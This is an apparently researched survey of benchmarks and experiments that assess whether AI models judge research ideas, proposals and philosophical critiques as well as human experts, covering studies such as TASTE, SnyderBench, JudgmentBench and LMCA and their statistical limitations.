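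Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. Of the 49 people who wrote the human ideas, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, so these were not their best ideas, and the novelty result supports at most a claim about typical ideas produced at short notice.

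The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half's scores put these ideas in the same group 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Conference reviewers of finished papers reach about 72% on the same measure.

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

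| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. It is less clear that the human ideas ended up better. Their final lead is significant on three of the four measures if all 181 reviews are counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. When the scores for each idea are averaged, none of the final differences is significant.

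Chance may have exaggerated the reversal. The AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in the first study, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in that study. The human ideas had started slightly below their group's average. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average when new reviewers do the scoring. This could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point swing in effectiveness, which would leave more than half of it unexplained.

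Much of the rest probably comes from what reviewers could see only after the ideas were executed. Before execution, many reviewers assumed when scoring that the method would work. Afterwards they could check whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, the ones that had seemed most exciting tended to get lower excitement scores once someone had tried them.

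Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so both studies are weak evidence about current models. TasteVal, which scores finished solutions, has since found a newer model ahead of typical experts on well-defined tasks. But a researcher who had seen only the first ratings would have concluded that the AI had the better ideas. The weakness of those ratings lies with the reviewers, so it affects any study that relies on initial ratings alone, whichever model it tests.

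### Citations

Carrying out the 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours, so other researchers have looked for measures of success that take less work to collect, such as a paper's citation count.

*TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with rewards by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. AI models read short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, and chose between them in pairs. *TastyBench* converted these choices into Elo ratings and compared them with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. *TastyBench* concluded that the models do not have superhuman research taste, but it did not test any people, who might have done even worse.

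Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got far better results. They used about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to train models to pick the paper with clearly more citations. The best trained model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, practically the same as GPT-5.4's 81.6% without this training. Random guessing would score 25%, because inconsistent answers counted as wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' test of predicting experiments. Training also helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so the models had probably learned more than which research groups are famous.

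Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the contrast. Tong and colleagues' models read whole abstracts, which usually mention results, and the gap in citations between papers was always clear. *TastyBench* left out the results and used papers on closely related topics that all had at least 20 citations. It therefore comes closer to testing judgment of ideas, while Tong and colleagues tested judgment of finished papers. Tong and colleagues' main results don't include a human baseline either.

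A judge with better taste than the field could score lower on both tests. If the better of two papers gets more citations 80% of the time, a judge who always recognises the better paper would score 80%, slightly below Tong and colleagues' trained model. Someone who knows nothing about quality but predicts scientific fashion perfectly would score 100%. Nobody knows how often the better paper actually gets more citations. The figure probably rises over decades as neglected work gets noticed, but both tests include papers only a few years old, so a judge may be marked wrong for preferring a good paper that the field has not yet noticed.

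### Journal decisions

Journals decide much sooner, and prestigious ones reject most of what they receive. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used these decisions in eight fields. The researchers sorted each field's journals into four tiers and turned recent articles into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods and results. The judge had to match each pitch to the tier of the journal that published the article.

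Only the management test had a human baseline. It used 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, and an expert panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| Experts' majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
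| Four models trained on past journal decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

The frontier models rated the pitches too highly. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The trained models were trained on about 4,500 earlier pitches labelled with their tiers. The best of them was a small model that would do much worse than the frontier models at most other tasks. In psychology, where no experts took part, training brought accuracy to 85.5%.

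Much of the frontier models' difficulty seems to come from placing the boundaries between tiers. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. A trained version of GPT-4.1 scored 84.3%, a much smaller lead than in the four-tier test. The experts hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better, so the four-tier score probably understates their judgment too. They did not take the paired test, which would have compared them with the models more fairly.

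The trained models are clearly better than these experts at predicting where a pitch was published, but this does not show that they have better taste. Journal editors saw the methods and results, so a good idea that its authors tested badly may have ended up in a low tier, and a perfect judge of ideas would lose marks for rating it highly. Where journals favour safe work over novel work, a bias that Gong and colleagues acknowledge, such a judge would also lose marks, while a model trained on the journals' decisions could gain marks by copying that bias.

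Another of their experiments shows that the score depends closely on current editorial practice. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7% of the pitches, while the same model trained on recent decisions was right on 58.3% of the same pitches. The one trained on older decisions predicted the top tier about 50% too often. It had learned a standard that journals no longer applied.

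### How noisy reviewers are

Journals and conferences base their decisions largely on reviews, and two experiments measured how much those decisions depend on who the reviewers are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment the two ran in 2014 as chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

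In both experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of decisions. They accepted only about 23% of the papers, so a program that rejected everything would also have matched a committee's decisions 77% of the time. An AI that agrees with reviewers as often as they agree with each other may therefore have no judgment, unless the test contains similar numbers of good and bad papers.

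The noise seems to extend beyond one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from the records of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and reproduces the 23% by simulating two committees with three reviewers per paper. Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After correcting for each reviewer's general strictness, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions the other reviewers did not share.

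They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). The two did correlate among rejected papers, so the reviewers could recognise weak work but couldn't rank good work by its later influence. Citations and review scores therefore rank the accepted papers differently, and neither can show which ranking is right.

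*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagree less than the human committees did. Cortes and Lawrence had warned against reading too much into consistency, because two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

### Proposals with flawed methods

Reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, so their scores should be most useful for testing whether an AI can spot weak papers. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 ICLR submissions whose reviewers largely agreed on whether the methods were sound. They reduced each paper to a proposal without results and asked twelve AI models whether its methods were sound.

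The models approved 91.8% of the proposals with high reviewer scores but also 74.0% of those with low scores. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the low-scoring proposals, but also only 36.2% of the high-scoring ones. GPT-5.4's approval of high-scoring proposals fell from about three-quarters to none. The approval rate therefore depended more on the wording of the request than on the proposals.

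The reviewers had an advantage because they had read full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without results, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The published percentages can also be used to score these researchers against the original reviewers. The researchers approved about 8% of the proposals with low reviewer scores and 58% of those with high scores. Their average accuracy across the two groups was 75%, compared with 69% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' average approval rates on the same proposals were 65% and 84%. Given the same limited information, the researchers were much less likely than the average model to approve low-scoring proposals, but only modestly more accurate than the best model.

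A judge better than the reviewers would probably beat most of these models, because many of the low scores must reflect real flaws. But near the top of the scale, it would lose marks for finding flaws that all the reviewers missed, perhaps because the results looked good. The researchers rejected 50 proposals that the reviewers rated highly, and the scores can't show how many of those rejections were correct.

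### What a field publishes next

Citations, journal decisions and reviews all concern work that someone has already chosen to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate skill of choosing what to work on by comparing AI proposals with the papers that researchers published next. It gave six AI models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, and they wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Another model then checked whether the proposals shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan with papers from 2026.

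Human papers seldom match one another closely, so Zhong and colleagues used the rate at which the 2026 papers matched each other as the human level. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on cited literature. They matched human papers on the problem far more often than on the approach, and writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

The human level is a demanding comparison because the researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could talk to colleagues and react to new results during the year, while the models had only the older literature. Proposals written by researchers under the same restriction would be a fairer baseline.

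The match score penalises originality because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of gets no credit. It also did not identify the best model. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers who did not know which documents came from AI gave it the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and averaged 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

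Zhong and colleagues used the same reviews to test whether proposals without a human counterpart were overlooked opportunities. The reviewers rated these proposals 26 points below comparable human papers on expected success, compared with 15 points below for proposals with a counterpart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without a counterpart were mostly weaker ideas.

That may be true, but the evidence is limited. Reviewers who share their field's blind spots would also rate an overlooked opportunity poorly, and Si and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable forecasts of success can be. Reviewers correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, so the reviews were not fully blind in practice. The human papers had another advantage, since researchers often abandon failed ideas before publication.

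### Hypotheses that reach the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents, ranks research hypotheses without using any of these records. The agents propose and criticise hypotheses, and the system compares them to produce Elo ratings. A high rating therefore means only that the system tended to choose a hypothesis over its alternatives.

Si and colleagues' first study gives some reason to doubt such rankings. Their system also ran a tournament among its own ideas, and one of the researchers separately picked 49 ideas from the same pool. Only 17 of the researcher's picks were among the 49 the tournament selected. Reviewers scored the researcher's picks somewhat higher overall, at 5.34 compared with 4.85 for the tournament's, although they rated the ideas before anyone had carried them out.

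Some of the co-scientist's hypotheses have been tested in the laboratory with encouraging results, including drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. Human specialists helped choose which candidates to test, which is sensible when experiments are expensive, but the successes therefore reflect their judgment as well as the system's. There have also been few tests. Three successes among five chosen drugs would be impressive if only one candidate in fifty would have worked, but unremarkable if half would have. To find out what the Elo rating adds, researchers would have to test randomly chosen hypotheses from both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

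One test avoided the problem of choosing candidates. Microbiologists asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which they had already worked out in unpublished experiments. It proposed the same mechanism they had found. A large set of such questions would show whether its tournament ranks true hypotheses above false ones, because the test would count failures as well as successes.

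## Research proposals judged by experts

A laboratory choosing its next project can't wait for citations or journal decisions, so it usually asks experienced researchers which proposals they prefer. TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, uses such preferences as its answer key. It covers AI safety research, where it may be unclear whether a project was a wise choice even after it is finished, because many of the risks concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

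### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly automatic, left 45 questions with three short proposals each, or 135 in total.

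Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four of them working on each question. They scored every proposal from 1, for a typical AI-written idea, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might suggest, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Partners who have just talked may agree only because one talked the other into a mistake, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately.

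### How often the researchers agreed

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was no higher, at 49%. It was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversations probably added something that averaging could not. But the 68% and 57% figures each come from only a few dozen comparisons.

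Kahneman and Klein warned that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are sound. In TASTE, confidence predicted agreement, at least after a colleague had challenged the judgment. No one knows whether it also predicted being right, because the proposals were never carried out.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

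| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
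| Other | 19% |

About a third of the experts' disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which a conversation can often resolve. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about how well a technique would work, but they can't settle how to weigh novelty against feasibility. Pairs on which experts disagreed about that weighting may have no single correct answer for an AI to find.

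To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After they limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs from 50 proposals remained. They estimate that other researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time.

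The estimate is rough, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs Baig and colleagues randomly dropped. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, including 38 from one of them, so the answer key mostly reflects their taste.

### What the models scored

A model that guesses will get about 50%, give or take some luck. The standard deviation of its score on 92 independent pairs is

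√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points. A guesser will therefore land more than ten points from 50% about one time in twenty.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have been at least that high about half the time. The 19 scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. They therefore provide little evidence that any of these models is better than another at this task.

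Repeated proposals add to the uncertainty. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. Haiku 4.5, a small older model, scored 56% on the full test but only 40% on the 52 pairs without those four proposals. On the same 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. That eight-point gap, down from 17 points on the full test, could easily be chance with so few pairs.

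Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose 12 points, from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. The rise was also 12 points, from 46% to 58%, when the model had to score one proposal at a time. Both results use the same 92 pairs, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

The main scores also measure how well a model predicts a particular researcher's preferences, which is slightly different from taste. Baig and colleagues gave each model the group's background and the scoring instructions before asking for its prediction. When they asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Haiku 4.5's from 56% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. The ranking of the models therefore depends on which question they are asked.

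None of the nine models released after Fable 5 scored higher, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models each scored 48%, well within the range expected from random guessing.

Another objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had long to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. The leading models typically produced no more than a few thousand tokens per answer. A laboratory would spend longer on a decision that commits two people for four months, and TASTE doesn't show how either side would do with more time. The models also worked alone, whereas the human figure of 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

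### Where models and researchers differ

Some of the models' disagreements with the researchers were plainly mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave each by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to score higher, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders before scoring.

The models also gave too much weight to the question the proposals were meant to answer. The instructions told judges to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge only its quality. Even so, when both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications focused mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared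 one, or about three pairs per model. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions but only 31% on pairs from the same question when it could see that question.

Other differences are harder to classify. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83, but had almost no relation to their ratings of novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated more strongly with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with their ratings of importance (at most 0.23).

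The models may be bad at recognising which projects matter, or the researchers, who had ten minutes and knew the literature well, may have given too much credit to ideas they hadn't seen before. A model loses the same number of points in both cases.

### What the filtering removes

Some filtering was necessary because if two researchers agree only 53% of the time, the answer key is mostly noise, and even an excellent judge would not score much above 50%. Filtering for agreement makes the test fairer to a better judge, as long as the researchers' errors are independent.

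Shared error has the opposite effect. Suppose the researchers all prefer the better proposal on 30% of pairs, all prefer the worse one on 10%, and each pick at random on the other 60%. Across all pairs, a perfect judge would match a researcher's preferences 60% of the time, while another researcher would match them 70% of the time. If only the pairs on which the researchers agree are kept, shared errors rise from 10% of the pairs to 25%, so the perfect judge scores 75% and every researcher scores 100%. Filtering makes the answer key far more consistent, but it also increases the perfect judge's apparent disadvantage from 10 points to 25.

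Baig and colleagues selected pairs for one researcher's confidence and a large difference in score, not directly for agreement. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores favoured the opposite proposal. Both filters still raised agreement, as intended, but a belief that everyone in a field holds is also likely to produce confident judgments and large differences in score. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same research community and were instructed to judge as mentors in Anthropic's programme would. It is unknown how many errors they share.

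The filter also changes which skill the test measures. The 135 proposals can form 9,045 pairs, and the final 92 are about 1% of them. Only eight of the 50 proposals in those pairs had a score of 4 or 5 from the researcher who supplied the answer, so most pairs compare a weak proposal with a mediocre or decent one. These choices are easier, as the NeurIPS reviews suggested. TASTE leaves out most of the close comparisons, for which a laboratory would want a better judge than its own staff.

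TASTE supports the claim that the models it tested are poor substitutes for these researchers, at least when asked for quick opinions. It cannot show that a model judges proposals better than the researchers do, because their preferences are the answer key. To test that, someone would have to carry out both proposals from a sample of contested pairs, as Si and colleagues did with single ideas.

### Better designs, weaker questions

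*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test in which graders compared AI research proposals with the work of James Snyder, a leading researcher on American politics and Hall's former adviser. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, each read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

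PhD candidates in American politics and AI graders then compared these proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing who had written which. For each pair, they judged which study's design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody yet knew the results, which study would teach more about something important.

The models' research designs improved quickly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every frontier model released since January 2026 to Snyder's. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates groups that are otherwise alike.

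This result is weaker than beating Snyder today would be. Some of his papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become much stricter about evidence for cause and effect. The models could draw on all the newer methods. Snyder also had to find data and finish his studies, whereas a model can propose an elegant natural experiment without checking that the records exist. Hall and Myers suggest that a comparison with ideas Snyder has not yet published would be interesting, and it would remove the first problem.

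Graders mostly found the AI proposals' questions less valuable than Snyder's, but the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Both findings can hold because a group can have a clear average preference even when its members agree on particular cases only slightly more often than chance. If each grader independently preferred Snyder's question in a random 65% of pairs, two graders would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of all pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Over a few hundred comparisons, the preference for Snyder's questions would still be far too strong to be luck.

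Such a result could show that Snyder's questions are better on average, even though the graders are unreliable on any single pair. But a researcher who wants to use AI to choose a topic needs to know which of a model's questions are good, and the result couldn't show that. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. The graders didn't know who had written the proposals, so this explanation works only if they could often guess.

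### When the judges will use the result

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models a design task that its own staff could judge as users. The task is one of a set that tests skills needed for automating AI research, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful.

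METR's researchers build and run evaluations for a living, so their opinion of whether a design is useful to them is close to a direct measure of its usefulness. By contrast, a person who will never carry out a proposal can only predict how it would turn out. The verdict was also uniform, unlike the split opinions in TASTE. But a score of zero doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, and its meaning depends on how often the same staff would find a human designer's first draft useful. The staff could also have overlooked a good design that didn't fit the way METR works.

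The result contrasts with TasteVal, where the best models did better than typical experts at choosing experiments. Those tasks had a fixed goal and returned a score within minutes. Someone who designs an evaluation must first decide what is worth measuring, and may not find out for months whether the evaluation measures it.

Baig and colleagues report that in December 2025, Anthropic researchers used an earlier AI system to generate 40 proposals, picked the best two by hand, and submitted them to the first round of selection for the Fellows Program. None of the selectors realized that an AI had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few to measure anything precisely, and the better result was partly due to the researchers picking the best of the 40.

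### Equal ratings from judges who disagree

Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare AI proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time. Judges who choose at random will rate any two groups of proposals equally, however different the groups are, so a tie is little evidence that the AI has caught up unless the judges can reliably tell good proposals from bad.

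The same caution applies in part to a physics and astronomy study by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. One specialist and three AI systems from mid-2025 each wrote a one-page plan for each of eight projects. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, and with only eight human plans, the study could have missed even a moderate difference in quality.

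Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones. They also correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, whereas the human reviewers were right about three-quarters of the time. The AI reviewers may favour writing that resembles their own, or the scoring guide may have caused the higher scores. The guide gave marks for complete lists of tools and for planning against risks. AI plans typically contained both, often as boilerplate, so a reviewer who applied the guide literally would have scored them highly. In either case, a funder that let these models choose would support more AI-written plans, with no evidence that the projects would go better.

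### Scores or comparisons

Scoring guides of this kind, called rubrics, are one of two common ways of collecting expert opinion. The other is to show an expert two pieces of work and ask which is better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), built by Stanford Law School, Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, tested both methods on 30 legal tasks of the kind that large law firms handle. AI systems produced work at three intended levels of quality for each task. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between pairs, with the same lawyers using both methods on the same work.

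The lawyers' choices between pairs recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.494 to 1.021, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing between pairs also took less than half as long as scoring. The same pattern appeared when AI models did the grading.

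One advantage of direct comparison is that a judge's strictness doesn't affect the result. Suppose a lenient researcher gives two proposals 4 and 3, and a strict one gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the first. But if the first proposal is scored only by the strict researcher (2) and the second only by the lenient one (3), the second will appear better.

TASTE often combines scores from different people to estimate human agreement, which weakens the estimate. When Baig and colleagues counted only researchers who had scored both proposals in a pair, agreement with the answer key was 83%, although this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from the method of collecting their opinions.

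JudgmentBench could compare the two methods because its creators had set the order of quality in advance. Nobody can do that for real research proposals, and differences deliberately put into a document may be easier to see than those between two serious ideas. Pairwise choices also give only an order, so they can show which of two proposals is better but not whether either is worth funding.

Neither method corrects an error that all the experts share, although a rubric might catch a flaw that every lawyer overlooks if its writer had thought to include it.

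## Philosophical arguments without agreed answers

Utilitarianism is the theory that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Unlike a disputed research proposal, which a laboratory can carry out to see what happens, it can't be tested by experiment, and philosophers have no accepted method for deciding whether it is correct. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the term "conceptual" for questions like this, where nobody can check the answers but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), tests how well AI models weigh such arguments.

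### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument about it works. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism only for cases where a finite amount of wellbeing is at stake, and Bob objects that the theory breaks down when the amount is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can both see that Bob's objection doesn't apply to Alice's claim, even if they never agree on the theory itself.

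LMCA therefore pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, and specialists rate the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues also assume that weighing arguments helps people reach true conclusions, which is a separate question. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, of which four matter most:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
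- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much damage the critique does. In the rubric's example, a position rests on two independent claims, X and Y, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. Without X, its chance would be 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique cuts the probability of X by 60%, its strength is 0.6 and the product is 0.2. This matches the damage to Z, whose probability falls by a fifth, from 75% to 60%. Raters start from this product when they give an overall rating, then adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes.

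### A critique that fails and one that succeeds

Many philosophers hold that no description of how things are can, by itself, establish how they ought to be. One text in LMCA claims to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and according to the text, both premises are purely descriptive. The first is that someone holds a certain belief, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

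One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the word appears only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who denies that moral obligations exist could still accept the premise. Three raters gave this critique full marks for centrality and clarity, but 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Their overall ratings were 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique attacks the second premise. The argument works only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs, but then the premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique full marks for strength and overall ratings between 0.95 and 1.

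Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 overall. It wrote that the premise only describes a belief, but still treated the embedded "ought" as a fatal flaw.

A defender of the argument could still reply that any statement about whether beliefs are true is descriptive, and three raters' agreement doesn't refute that. To rate these critiques, the raters had to decide whether the argument succeeds, which is the question the text is about. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that ratings sometimes depend on a contested conclusion, but they found that raters disagreed much more often about how to interpret a text.

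### How far the raters agree

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper, its lead author, had rated all but 16 of the critiques. With only 679 more ratings than critiques, more than half of the critiques had just one rating, so the answer key was mostly Cooper's judgment.

Cooper and colleagues checked that judgment against other specialists' judgments on the 2025 version of the dataset. They measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, where 0 means perfect agreement. On 209 critiques that both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other specialists were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

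In a more thorough check, four to six people separately rated each of up to 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. Individuals' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. The people had an advantage, because their own revised ratings counted towards that average.

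Some of the noise in the ratings came from simple oversights. Cooper's first ratings of these critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, but before she saw anyone else's, the difference fell to 0.077. In the full dataset, she rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI models. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses any that she and the models share.

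The discussions left three large disagreements unresolved. One concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. A critique of the text compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall ratings from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

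Most other large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters nearly agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. This supports the assumption behind LMCA, but the raters were collaborators and friends of the project who shared a rubric. Philosophers from other traditions might agree with them less.

### Scoring a model's ratings

One way to score a model is to check whether it puts critiques of the same position in the right order. In the 2025 paper, the penalty for a mistake is larger when the human ratings are further apart. Suppose Cooper rated two critiques 0.8 and 0.3. The penalty is 0 if the model rates the first one higher, 0.5 if it rates the second one higher, and 0.25 if it rates them equally. The penalty for reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 is only 0.02, since a difference that small may be noise. The calculation averages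 the penalties for each position and then across positions.

This pairwise ranking loss doesn't depend on how high a model's scores are overall. Many other measures would reward a model for giving low scores that match the poor average quality of critiques in LMCA, even if its scores didn't separate good critiques from bad ones.

GPT-5 had the lowest loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings lose half of what is at stake on average, so GPT-5 lost a little under a quarter. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

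The scores may overstate how well the models judge arguments. AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its argument.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

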